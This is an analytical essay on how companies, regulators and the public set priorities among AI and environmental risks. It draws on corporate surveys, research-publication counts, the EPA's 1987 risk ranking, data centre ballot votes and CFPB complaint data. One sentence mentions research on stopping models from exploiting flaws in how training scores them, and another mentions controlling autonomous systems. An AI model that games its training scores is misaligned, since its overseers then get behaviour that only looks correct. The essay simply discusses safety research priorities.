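In April 2026, 59% of the public and 56% of investors told Just Capital that companies should spend more than 5% of their AI investment, excluding infrastructure, on safety. Among corporate leaders, 54% thought that up to 5% was right, so at most 46% can have wanted more. The gap between leaders and the public is probably not due to chance, but the gap between leaders and investors could easily be, because both of those samples were small.

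The three groups disagree much more about supporting workers who lose their jobs to AI. Some 58% of the public, 43% of investors and 17% of leaders wanted companies to spend more than 5% of AI investment on this support. The public was about as willing to fund displaced workers as safety, while leaders were far more willing to pay for safety. Leaders' support for spending this much on displaced workers has roughly doubled since autumn 2025, but that is only about eight more people.

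The help companies already give follows a similar pattern. In April, 68% of leaders said their organisation provided AI training, 31% career counselling and help finding new work, 27% advance notice of layoffs, and 13% an industry-wide fund for displaced workers. Training makes the remaining staff more productive, so the company gets much of the benefit, whereas notice and displacement funds mainly help people who are leaving. Just Capital argues that most companies have not yet cut enough jobs to need such programmes, and only 19% of leaders reported significant cuts. This may explain why few companies have these programmes, but not why so few leaders thought that companies in general should spend more than 5%.

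Leaders' support for environmental spending seems to depend on who would pay. In the autumn, few had included environmental impact in their own AI plans, but in April 73% supported requiring data centre operators to compensate local communities for higher energy costs and environmental damage, almost the same share as among investors and the public. Many of their companies probably run no large data centres, so they would pay only if the operators raised their prices.

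### Which risks companies work on

In December 2025 and January 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations on which AI risks they were reducing (*State of AI trust in 2026*, 2026). The respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in these areas. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) collaborated on the survey and published results for 15 risks in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The table shows ten of these risks.

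| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively mitigate it | Change in mitigation since the previous survey (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | +16 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | +8 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | +3 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | −2 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 51% | 40% | +2 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | New item |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | −3 |
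| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | −7 |
| Job displacement | 16% | 11% | −1 |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | +2 |

Companies that neglect a risk mostly do so because they do not consider it relevant. Of every 100 organisations, 94 did nothing about environmental impact, and about 86 of those 94 had not called it relevant. McKinsey emphasises the gap between the risks companies consider relevant and those they mitigate, and describes it as especially pronounced for intellectual property and privacy. In Stanford HAI's figures, however, that gap is wider for autonomous actions (15 points) and explainability (13 points) than for either.

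A company can expect to cause a harm without treating it as a risk. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June. Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 39% expected it to shrink the workforce over the following year, more than twice the share of organisations in the trust survey that considered job displacement a relevant risk. Such forecasts have been too high before. In 2025, 32% expected cuts, but only 14% reported any a year later.

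Past harm explains part of the order in the table. In McKinsey's 2025 global survey, 30% of respondents reported harm from inaccuracy, 10% from cybersecurity problems and 8% from compliance problems, according to IDM's *McKinsey*, a trade-press report. The share of organisations mitigating inaccuracy is a little over twice the share harmed by it, compared with about six times for cybersecurity and compliance. These ratios are rough because the figures come from different samples. Companies may be guarding against events that are rare but expensive for them, such as a large breach or fine. Their precautions may also be the reason few have been harmed.

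For someone wrongly refused a loan, the most important risk is equity and fairness. The share of organisations mitigating this risk fell from 29% to 22% in a year, while the share calling it relevant fell less, from 34% to 30%. The fall in mitigation is larger than chance would usually produce, but the two surveys may have reached different kinds of organisation. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the earlier survey, which covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries.

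The McKinsey surveys have two further weaknesses. A company can say it mitigates inaccuracy whether it gives staff a one-hour course on AI errors or spends $10 million on testing, so the table shows which risks companies address better than how much they do about them. McKinsey also sells advice on managing AI, so it has an interest in finding that companies have work left to do. Stanford HAI's involvement makes the results more credible, but its analysis used the same answers and so is not an independent check.

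Other business surveys come from firms with similar interests. The insurance broker Gallagher found that between 43% and 56% of organisations had adopted each mitigation measure it asked about, according to *AI Adoption Accelerates as Governance and Risk Lag*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that three-quarters of the senior leaders surveyed by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG were worried about AI's cybersecurity and privacy risks.

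Studies of company documents are a better check, though they measure disclosure, not spending. Jaworski and Sutton found that British annual reports mentioned cybersecurity far more often than effects on the workforce or the environment, and McKinsey's table shows the same pattern. The documents and McKinsey's survey differ mainly on fairness. The 100 large companies that Saeri and colleagues studied acknowledged discrimination more often than any other AI risk, but McKinsey's respondents ranked fairness well down the list. Very large companies may face more scrutiny over discrimination, or they may find it easier to acknowledge discrimination than to reduce it.

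### How large the budgets are

The trust survey also asked how much organisations expected to invest in responsible AI, which covered specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. Most of those with less than $1 billion in annual revenue expected to invest under $5 million. Among those with at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more, including 22% that budgeted at least $50 million. Most companies in this larger group expected to spend less than $25 million, which is about 0.08% of $30 billion.

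The same sums look much larger when measured against AI budgets. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 28% of respondents said their organisations spent more than 10% of their information and communication technology budgets on AI. Suppose a company with $30 billion in revenue spends 4% of it on technology (an invented figure) and a tenth of that on AI. Its AI budget is then $120 million. Most of the public wanted companies to spend more than 5% on safety, which here would be $6 million. If the company expects to spend $25 million on responsible AI, it already plans to spend about four times that amount. The example shows how much the comparison depends on what counts as safety, which Just Capital's question left undefined.

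McKinsey found that organisations investing at least $25 million in AI safety were more likely to attribute over 5% of their operating profit to AI, and concluded that such investment creates value. But the causation could easily run the other way, because a company that profits from AI has more money for safety and more to lose from a failure. Company size could also matter, since the largest companies are the most likely to have $25 million to spend.

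None of these figures shows how companies divide the money among risks. A company could report a $25 million budget and spend nearly all of it on security and legal advice.

### What developers study

Published research gives a partial record of where AI developers put their safety effort, since every paper takes staff time and often computing power. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers about safety and reliability and sort them by topic. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to each one's share of the authors.

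The companies concentrated on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with eight areas where deployed systems could do serious harm. Only 4% of the companies' papers contained any of these words, compared with 6% of the universities'.

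The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, so it sounds lower than it should. Only about 16% of those papers concerned safety, so there was roughly one paper on the eight areas for every four on safety. The two groups overlap only partly, since many of the medical and financial papers were not about safety.

Comparing companies with universities is more informative. The last column of the table shows how many papers companies would have published on each topic if they had given it the same share of their output as universities did.

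| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 12 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive design | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 7 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 15 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 23 |
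| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 23 |

Companies published twice as much on accuracy as this comparison predicts and about a third as much on misinformation. Customers notice when a chatbot gets things wrong and may stop paying for it, while the people misled by false news articles are often not the company's customers. The pattern fits the idea that developers study the failures that cost them money. It could also arise because institutions study what they are well placed to study. Universities often have medical schools, which may explain their lead in medicine, and companies have access to their own models before release, which makes alignment and testing easier for them. The counts are small, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words.

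Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. If that concern influences the companies, self-interest cannot fully explain their priorities, because nearly all the harm from such a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. But alignment research also has commercial value. Techniques that make a model safer can also make it follow instructions better, and Strauss and colleagues say applied alignment work helped bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence.

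Companies may also do safety research that they never publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a laboratory may not want rivals to use safety work that also makes models more useful, such as a reliable way to stop models from exploiting flaws in how their training scores them. It may also withhold methods that would help it comply with stricter laws before its competitors can. Strauss and colleagues suggest that a company may also stay silent because records of bias or manipulation in its own product could expose it to legal claims. Paper counts may therefore understate work on both the most profitable and the most embarrassing topics.

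A newer count combines companies with universities, so it can't show what companies alone focus on. Stanford HAI found 1,521 papers on responsible AI at six leading conferences in 2025, up 19% in a year. Security and safety was the largest topic, with 641 papers, followed by fairness and bias with 462. Stanford HAI also checked which test results developers had published for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Most developers reported results on standard ability tests, but most entries for nine tests of safety and related qualities were blank. Developers do run internal safety tests, as Stanford HAI notes, but they seldom publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

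### Competing explanations

Companies could favour accuracy and security because failures there cost them money, investors want it, the law requires it, or the remedies are cheap. These explanations overlap, since a fine is also a loss to the company, but they lead to different predictions about some risks.

**Companies' own losses.** Displaced workers are the clearest case. Leaders are reluctant to spend more on them, most likely because the workers, and not the company, bear most of the cost of losing their jobs. Technical difficulty cannot explain this reluctance, since severance pay needs no new technology. Leaders were not simply adopting investors' views either, because investors were much more willing to support such spending. The law also doesn't stop a leader from telling a pollster that companies should pay more. However, the poll cannot rule out that some leaders instead believe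 governments should support these workers.

Just Capital's interviews with eight executives in late 2025 also suggest that companies think first about risks to themselves. The head of technology at a medical device manufacturer said that safety investment was growing, and gave protecting the company's design documents as the example. An engineer at another manufacturer said that an AI failure would damage the brand even if a supplier had agreed to cover the cost. Both described safety mainly as a way to avoid losses to the company, though two executives are too few to represent companies in general.

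**Investors' demands.** Just Capital's chief executive, Martin Whittaker, said that investors were giving business leaders "permission" to focus on safety, according to Semafor's *Investors vs. the public* (2025). Permission is weaker than a demand, and a poll does not show whether investors would sell shares or vote against directors over safety. Most investors expected AI to harm the environment, yet few companies in the trust survey were trying to reduce that harm. But far fewer investors were highly concerned about it, and they may never have pressed companies to act, so this doesn't show that they lack influence.

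Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026) describes what can happen when pressure on companies weakens. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft report their emissions, but OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI have not disclosed how much climate pollution their models cause. Many investors have gone quiet on the subject, US regulators have also retreated, and those three companies were not publicly listed. The example therefore can't separate the influence of investors from that of the law.

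**Legal duties.** In the trust survey, 60% of organisations said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 43% said the same of the AI Act. The GDPR's share had fallen by about five percentage points, while the AI Act's had risen by two. McKinsey argues from the declining influence of some rules that companies are moving away from compliance as a motive, but the share of organisations reporting no regulatory influence also fell, from 17% to 12%.

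The share of organisations mitigating inaccuracy rose by 16 points in a year, the largest change in McKinsey's table. Greater use of AI, which led companies to find more errors, is a more likely cause than compliance with these two laws. The share calling inaccuracy relevant rose by 14 points over the same period, while the laws' reported influence changed much less.

The law has a more visible effect on what developers publish. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits, so their publication may not mean that developers are spending more on safety.

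**Easier remedies.** Nearly every organisation that considers inaccuracy relevant seems to mitigate it, but only about two-thirds do the same for autonomous actions. This could be because having staff check an AI system's output is a familiar remedy for inaccuracy, while methods for controlling autonomous systems are newer. Stanford HAI points out that fairness is also hard to measure, because a test that works for hiring may not suit medical diagnosis. When organisations named their main obstacles to responsible AI, 59% chose gaps in knowledge and training and 48% chose limited resources, while only 14% chose a lack of executive support. But the survey covered obstacles in general, not the cost of reducing each risk, so it can't show whether companies neglect fairness because it is expensive to improve or because applicants bear the losses.

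Cybersecurity is the hardest case for telling the four explanations apart, because all of them predict heavy spending. Breaches are expensive for the company, investors worry about them, the law requires protection of personal data, and security departments already have the tools. Loan refusals may offer a clearer test when the AI Act's high-risk duties for credit scoring begin in December 2027. If European banks then spend more on testing for unfair refusals and similar banks elsewhere do not, the law will be the most likely reason. Researchers can make this comparison only if the banks disclose what they spend.

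## When public opinion sets priorities, and whether it should

Voters elect lawmakers, so they can get money spent on a risk that companies would have ignored. They may also direct the money at the wrong risks. The best-documented example is the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose staff in 1987 compared the agency's priorities with public opinion and with their own estimates of risk.

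### The 1987 ranking of environmental problems

By the mid-1980s, the EPA administered nine major statutes and had too little money to meet all the goals Congress had set in them. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987) described why the agency found it hard to choose among those goals. A homeowner near a toxic dump is not impressed to hear that other dumps are more dangerous, and Congress did not excuse the agency for missing one goal because it was working on a more important one. Managers argued over small increases and cuts within each programme and rarely asked whether to move money from one programme to another.

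Morgenstern headed the EPA office responsible for a study meant to change this. About 75 of the agency's managers and experts divided its field into 31 problems, such as hazardous air pollutants, abandoned waste sites and pesticide residues on food. Over about nine months, four groups ranked the problems by the cancer they caused, their other effects on health, their damage to ecosystems, and their effects on "welfare", such as haze and corroded materials. The groups did not combine the four rankings, and they did not consider how easy each risk was to reduce or whether people had accepted it voluntarily.

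The rankings relied heavily on judgement. For hazardous air pollutants, the staff had reasonably good data on about 30 chemicals and little or none on hundreds, possibly thousands, of others. They had to guess whether the 30 were the worst or only a small part of the problem.

No problem ranked high on all four measures, but the agency's effort did not follow the staff's rankings. It worked hard on hazardous waste sites and underground storage tanks, which the staff ranked medium or low. It did little about global warming or indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground), although the staff ranked each high on at least two measures.

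The agency's priorities were closer to public opinion. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, put the two rankings in one table in an article for *Environmental Risk*, a 1987 issue of the agency's magazine, EPA Journal. The public's ranks come from Roper Organization polls conducted between 1984 and 1986.

| Problem | Public's rank out of 15 | EPA staff's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium or low overall |
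| Outdoor air pollution | 4 | High or medium overall |
| Exposure to pollutants at work | 6 | High for health, low for ecosystems and welfare |
| Pesticide residues on food | 7 | High or medium overall |
| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High for health, low for ecosystems and welfare |
| Chemicals in consumer products | 11 | High for health, low for ecosystems and welfare |
| Global warming | 15 | Low for health, high for ecosystems and welfare |

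Morgenstern cautioned that the mismatch between effort and risk was not necessarily a mistake. The staff had ranked the risks that remained after existing controls. Some, such as industrial water pollution, may have ranked low because the agency had spent years controlling them, and they might return if it stopped. A bank that cut its security budget because it had suffered no recent leaks could likewise be mistaking the effect of its controls for a lack of risk. Morgenstern did not think this explained the low ranking of hazardous waste, which looked low-risk even without a long history of effort. He suspected that moving money to neglected problems would help, because the first dollars spent on a problem usually achieve the most, but the study had not tested this.

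### How opinion reached the budget

If public opinion drove the EPA's spending, it probably did so through legislation. In 1989 the EPA's new administrator, William Reilly, asked the agency's outside Science Advisory Board to review the study. According to the resulting report by 39 scientists and other experts, *Reducing Risk* (1990), the public had taken its worries to Congress, which passed laws that the EPA carried out with the money Congress provided. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also attributed the mismatch partly to about a dozen laws that left the EPA little freedom to set priorities across its programmes.

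The EPA's priorities may also have partly shaped public opinion, since a large federal programme to clean up toxic dumps probably taught people to fear them. The discovery of a notorious dump could have alarmed voters and legislators at the same time. Public opinion was probably a major cause of the EPA's priorities, but nobody measured how much of the budget it explained.

The advisers praised the 1987 study but doubted many of its rankings. The study's 31 problems followed the agency's existing laws and programmes, so the list mixed pollutants with their sources and with the people exposed to them. It also omitted habitat destruction and species loss, which the advisers placed among the most serious ecological risks. The advisers who reviewed the health rankings questioned whether the data could support any ranking. They considered the evidence of high risk relatively firm for only four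 health problems: outdoor air pollution, chemicals at work, indoor pollution and contaminated drinking water.

The EPA Science Advisory Board wanted the agency to put its effort where it could reduce risk the most. But the board also said that public perceptions contain values such as justice and equity, which government must protect, and that science alone should not determine policy. According to EPA Journal (1991), Reilly used the report's release to start a national debate on how far science should set priorities. The 1987 study later became what LSU Law calls a "cudgel" for people who wanted to require cost-benefit analysis of all environmental protections. A ranking intended to move money between problems can therefore help people who want to spend less overall.

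### Data centres on the ballot

Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres on 3 November 2026, and sided against the industry in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 27 approved measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13, voters presumably rejected proposals that would have helped a project. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial developments.

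Some measures had direct consequences. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter and that voters in Piqua, Ohio, removed the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta data centre. Other measures probably had no direct consequences, since Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), also includes advisory questions.

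More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so many of the votes took place where opponents were already organised, rather than in a random sample of the country. But opposition seems widespread, because 76% of voters in an NBC News exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

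Residents can block a data centre because it needs land and permits in a particular place, whereas someone refused a loan has nothing comparable to withhold from the bank. Politicians had begun to respond before the election. Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums (Rogelberg 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Six weeks before the election, Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits. He lost to a challenger who had campaigned for a moratorium.

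Some evidence suggests that the votes affected what companies were willing to pay. Gioino (2026) reported in *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout* that OpenAI pledged two days after the votes to cover its own power bills and post financial guarantees. The timing suggests a response to the elections, but OpenAI may have planned the pledge earlier, and the pledge doesn't show that it has spent any money. The pledge also addresses only some of the complaints, which included water use and air pollution as well as utility bills.

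A local veto protects only people who can vote on the project. A company turned away by one town may build in another where residents have less political influence, and Mahoney reports that data centres are already more likely to be in communities of colour. People elsewhere who are harmed by the carbon emissions have no vote on the site.

### The argument for giving affected people more weight

The case for letting affected people's ranking guide a firm's safety work has three premises and a conclusion:

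1. Affected people bear the harm.
2. They know facts about it that the firm lacks.
3. They did not consent to it.
4. Therefore, their priorities should guide what the firm does to reduce harm.

Affected people bear most of the loss from many AI failures, but a poll of the public mostly reaches people whom a given failure will not harm. In the Roper polls, 76% of respondents called chemical waste disposal a most serious environmental problem, while only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to home to threaten their own health. The harm people bear is a good reason to consult the neighbours of a dump or refused loan applicants, but a weaker reason to follow a national poll. The people who pay for a remedy matter too. If a bank charges its borrowers for more careful testing, those borrowers may rank wrongful refusals lower than the refused applicants do.

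Affected people also know things that a firm does not. An applicant may see that her file lists a debt she has repaid, and a resident may notice that a well is running dry. But this knowledge covers only what they can observe. Radon, for example, has no colour or smell. The American employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected their firms to grow, while American executives expected job cuts. Affected people's knowledge is therefore a good reason to let them add risks to a firm's list and correct its facts, but not to let them remove a risk they haven't noticed.

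Consent is a matter of degree. The loan applicant chose to apply, though she could hardly have negotiated how the bank would score her, and her husband may not know that the bank used his salary. A data centre's neighbours may have agreed to nothing. Their lack of consent is a reason to give them a right to refuse or a right to compensation, but a firm could grant either without adopting their ranking of risks. If everyone who had not consented could refuse, a few people could also block projects that would benefit many others.

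Compensation may not adequately replace consent. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that President Trump's "data center dividend" appears to have backfired. Some opponents object more to unfairness than to the cost. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a Texas organiser who said rural residents resented officials who were closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

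Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if acting on affected people's ranking also served them better, by their own standards, than acting on someone else's. That depends on why their ranking differs from the experts'.

### Different values or mistaken facts

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that lay people have a broader idea of risk than experts do. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he summarised studies in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. The experts' judgements closely followed expected annual deaths. Lay people gave more weight to whether a hazard was dreaded, uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic or unfairly distributed. They could estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked, so ignorance of the death toll cannot explain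 the whole difference.

Hammitt, in *Comparative Risk Analysis*, found a similar emphasis on deaths among 56 people attending a 1996 conference on risk, most of them specialists or students in related fields. They sorted 24 risks into three groups by their importance for government. Of the attendees, 62% put car accidents in the top group and 4% put airline accidents there. The danger of smoking to smokers was in the top group for 67%, but second-hand smoke for only 20%. Someone who cared mainly about consent might reverse the order of the two smoking risks, because smokers chose to smoke.

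Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm leads Congress to write rigid laws, and that regulators then waste money removing the last traces of small risks. One of his examples was a mostly clean waste site in New Hampshire, where further cleanup would have cost about $9 million. It would have let children safely eat small amounts of the soil on 245 days a year instead of 70, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants to set priorities across agencies.

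In *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of a book by Slovic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein agreed with Slovic that people can reasonably care about more than the number of deaths. But he thought much of the public's disagreement with experts came from ordinary mistakes, such as judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. In his view, government should respond to people's values but not to their factual errors.

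The main question is how much of the disagreement would remain if people had better information. Hammitt cites a survey in which people would pay more to avoid catching HIV from a blood transfusion than to avoid hepatitis, even when the chance of hepatitis was 75 times higher. That choice was reasonable for anyone who considered HIV more than 75 times as bad, as some respondents may have, since HIV was usually fatal at the time. Others may have made an error by ignoring the odds.

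Vermont came closer to testing this in 1990. An informal survey had found that Vermonters worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon. A committee of 20 citizens then spent a year studying the evidence. Minard, who directed the project, reported in *A focus on risk* that the committee ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the state's highest risks and moved drinking water to the middle. This suggests that missing facts explained much of the public's original ranking, as Sunstein's view would predict. But the committee was small, and after a year of working with scientists its members may have adopted some of the scientists' values as well as their facts.

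### Two hard cases

Experts may call a feared harm rare because they average it over the whole population. Suppose a dump gives each of 1,000 people living nearby a 1 in 100 chance of cancer, while indoor pollution gives each of 100 million people a 1 in a million chance. The dump causes 10 cases and indoor pollution causes 100, so indoor pollution ranks first by total harm. Yet each of the dump's neighbours faces 10,000 times the risk that indoor pollution poses to any one person, and from waste that somebody else left there. They can understand the odds correctly and still reasonably ask for priority.

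The case for following people's fears is weaker when the risk is small for everyone. The loan applicant who divided $100 of the bank's money gave the most to preventing leaks, although she could expect to lose $3 a year from leaks and $80 from wrongful refusals. Fear is a real harm, as Allen acknowledges in the EPA Journal. But leaks would burden her more than refusals only if the harm from worrying about them was worth at least $77 a year more than the harm from worrying about refusals. Even then, better security would relieve her worry only if she knew about it. An honest explanation of the odds might help her more and cost less, though someone other than the bank should check the figures, because the bank would save money by reassuring her.

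People who breathed radon at home bore a severe harm they had never agreed to, but they did not rank it highly because they did not know about it. An agency that followed their ranking would have left them in danger. An applicant who does not know that a faulty model rejected her is in a similar position. Before a firm can serve such people, someone must discover the harm, and the firm must then consider how they would rank it if they knew about it.

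Experts can miss harms too, as the EPA's staff did when they left habitat loss off their list. At the 1996 conference, 93% of respondents put asteroid and comet impacts in the least important group. Hammitt cites an estimate that an object at least two kilometres wide strikes the Earth about once in a million years, and suggests that this risk may deserve more attention. If such an impact killed a quarter of the people alive in 1996, the average toll would be about 1,400 deaths a year, far below the 40,000 Americans who died in car accidents each year but still too many to ignore.

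### Experts estimate the harm and affected people judge its importance

One compromise is to let experts estimate how large each harm is and let affected people decide how much each kind of harm matters. Vermont's project worked roughly this way. Three groups of state employees estimated the damage to health, ecosystems and quality of life. The citizens' committee chose the problems, changing the list the employees had proposed, and approved the methods. It also asked residents what worried them and why before making the final ranking.

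The committee judged quality of life by seven criteria: recreation, economic well-being, the beauty of the surroundings, community spirit, peace of mind, fairness and the interests of later generations. With these criteria, the committee could count harms that a tally of illnesses would have missed. For example, the analysts found that landfills harmed the landscape, fairness and residents' peace of mind more than they harmed health and the environment.

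A bank could divide the work in the same way. In the spending model, wrongful refusals caused $3 million of expected harm a year and leaks caused $1 million. A panel of applicants and customers that accepted these estimates could rank leaks first only if it counted a dollar of harm from leaks more than three times as heavily as a dollar of harm from refusals. The panel might have good reasons for doing that, but it would have to give them openly. For wider AI risks, expert ratings such as those in the Delphi study could supply rough estimates of size.

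Facts and values are hard to separate completely. Minard points out that the EPA's method for estimating cancer risk tends to overstate the danger when data are uncertain, which is a moral choice. Analysts also have to decide whether to measure the risk to an average person or to the most exposed. How they group problems can also change the ranking. In Hammitt's survey, 64% of respondents put surface-water pollution in the top group, although the EPA's staff had ranked each of its parts medium or low. Giving citizens control over the list of problems, as Vermont did, reduces the experts' influence over such choices but does not remove it.

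In *Not by Risk Alone*, a 1992 *Yale Law Journal* article, Shifrin objected that budgets based on risk rankings could shut out other aims, such as spreading risks more equally. The compromise partly meets this objection, because citizens can count unfairness as a harm. But a ranking of harms still doesn't show how much it would cost to reduce each one, so a firm that always spent on the largest harm could miss cheaper ways to protect more people.

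A better-informed ranking also needs political support before it affects spending. Washington State held a large public summit to build support, and it passed a comprehensive clean air law after its own project ranked air pollution high. Vermont's next administration handled the follow-up mainly as an internal review, and Minard described the immediate effect as small. In 1991 Vermont's budget still matched the general public's ranking much more closely than the committee's.

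## Complaints data and consumer panels

A bank can find out what affected people worry about by reading their complaints or by asking a consumer panel. In the spending model, either method could correct the bank's estimate of how often it does harm. Published complaints could also raise the bank's share of the losses, because customers who read them may go elsewhere.

### The route of a complaint

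In the United States, customers can complain about a bank to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance. *Does the Disclosure of Consumer Complaints Reduce Racial Disparities in the Mortgage* (Li, 2023) reproduces a complaint from someone seeking a mortgage or refinancing who believed the bank was discriminating because of the race stated on the application.

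The CFPB forwards most complaints to the company within a day, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The company has 15 days to reply, or 60 if it first sends an interim explanation. It must also report whether it gave the customer money, some other remedy or only an explanation. In Li's example, the bank paid and didn't dispute the complaint. Li treats both as signs of misconduct, though a bank may also pay because arguing would cost more.

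In 2025 companies closed 86% of complaints about personal loans with only an explanation. They paid money in 3% of cases and offered another remedy in 4%.

The CFPB then adds the complaint to a public database, which lists the company, the product, the problem, the customer's location and the company's response. It also uses complaints to decide which companies to examine. Dou and Roh (2024), in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, found that banks with more mortgage complaints per loan in March 2013 faced more CFPB enforcement actions over the next five years and paid larger settlements. Bad practices could have caused both the complaints and the enforcement, so the complaints may not have led to the enforcement, but they did contain information about the banks' conduct.

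Third parties can't easily use the complaints process. A company can return a complaint from someone it has never done business with. If a bank's system misused the salary of an applicant's husband, his complaint might never reach the database.

### What the CFPB stopped publishing

From June 2015 the database also included customers' accounts of what had happened, if they agreed. The CFPB stopped publishing these narratives, along with its charts of the data, on 14 August 2026. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the agency, still requires it to maintain the database, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026).

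In its announcement, the CFPB called the narratives unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and said that publishing them needlessly harmed companies' reputations. It still collects them and shares them with other regulators, and it has moved the old ones to an online reading room. In *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly*, Jacobs (2026) describes repeatedly using the narratives to find stories about misconduct, and notes that companies had criticised the system for years. A consumer advocate quoted in NCLC's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* argues that hiding the details lets problems grow. In *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, Scott Pluta (2026) also opposes the change.

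The CFPB is right that complaints are unrepresentative. It received about 352,000 complaints in 2019 and 6.6 million in 2025, and 88% of those in 2025 concerned credit reports. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency blames much of the surge on social media influencers and on credit repair firms, which charge people to dispute entries in their credit records. Someone who ranked financial harms by complaint count would conclude that credit report errors matter more than all other problems combined.

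The CFPB has responded by making such complaints harder to file. People must now dispute an error with the credit bureau first, allow up to 45 days for an answer, and attest that their complaint is truthful, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. The agency has also introduced two-factor authentication, according to Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026). These steps will probably deter some mass-produced complaints, but they also give people with genuine complaints more reasons to give up.

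### Whether publication changed lenders

Dou and Roh studied the March 2013 release of mortgage complaints. In their Illinois example, Wells Fargo had many complaints from both McHenry County and Kendall County, while Bank of America had many only from McHenry. If published complaints deter applicants, Wells Fargo's applications should fall more relative to Bank of America's in Kendall than in McHenry. This comparison controls for anything that affected one bank everywhere, such as a national scandal, or every bank in one county, such as a local recession.

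Across the whole sample, an increase of one standard deviation in published complaints went with a 10.5% fall in a bank's mortgage applications from that county. The fall began in 2014, the year after publication. Lending to small businesses, which the mortgage complaints should not have affected, showed no similar change. Total mortgage applications did not fall either, so applicants seem to have moved from one bank to another. Publication raised the internalised share for the banks they left, because customers' bad experiences now led to lost business.

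The evidence that banks then behaved better is less direct. A bank with unusually many complaints in one month tends to have fewer the next, whether or not it changes anything. About 44% of a difference in complaint rates carried over to the following month before publication, compared with about 37% afterwards. Only banks with above-median complaint rates improved noticeably. They may have fixed the problems or become better at calming angry customers who would otherwise have complained to the government.

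The effect on applications faded in 2016 and 2017. Dou and Roh think this fits with banks having improved, but the study tracked the complaints on file in March 2013, and applicants may have stopped paying attention to old ones.

Li's study comes closer to the case of the wrongly refused loan. When the narratives became public in 2015, the database covered only banks with more than $10 billion in assets, so Li compared those banks with smaller ones before and after publication. At the larger banks, the extra interest that minority borrowers paid compared with similar white borrowers fell by 2.55 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Li puts the original gap at 2.7 basis points, which would make the reduction about 94%, but also describes the reduction as 87%, which implies an original gap of about 2.9.

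The gap in rejection rates was much larger and shrank by less. Minority applicants had been 7.7 percentage points more likely to be turned down, and the gap fell by 1.6 points. Li estimates that this helped more than 14,000 minority households a year get a mortgage.

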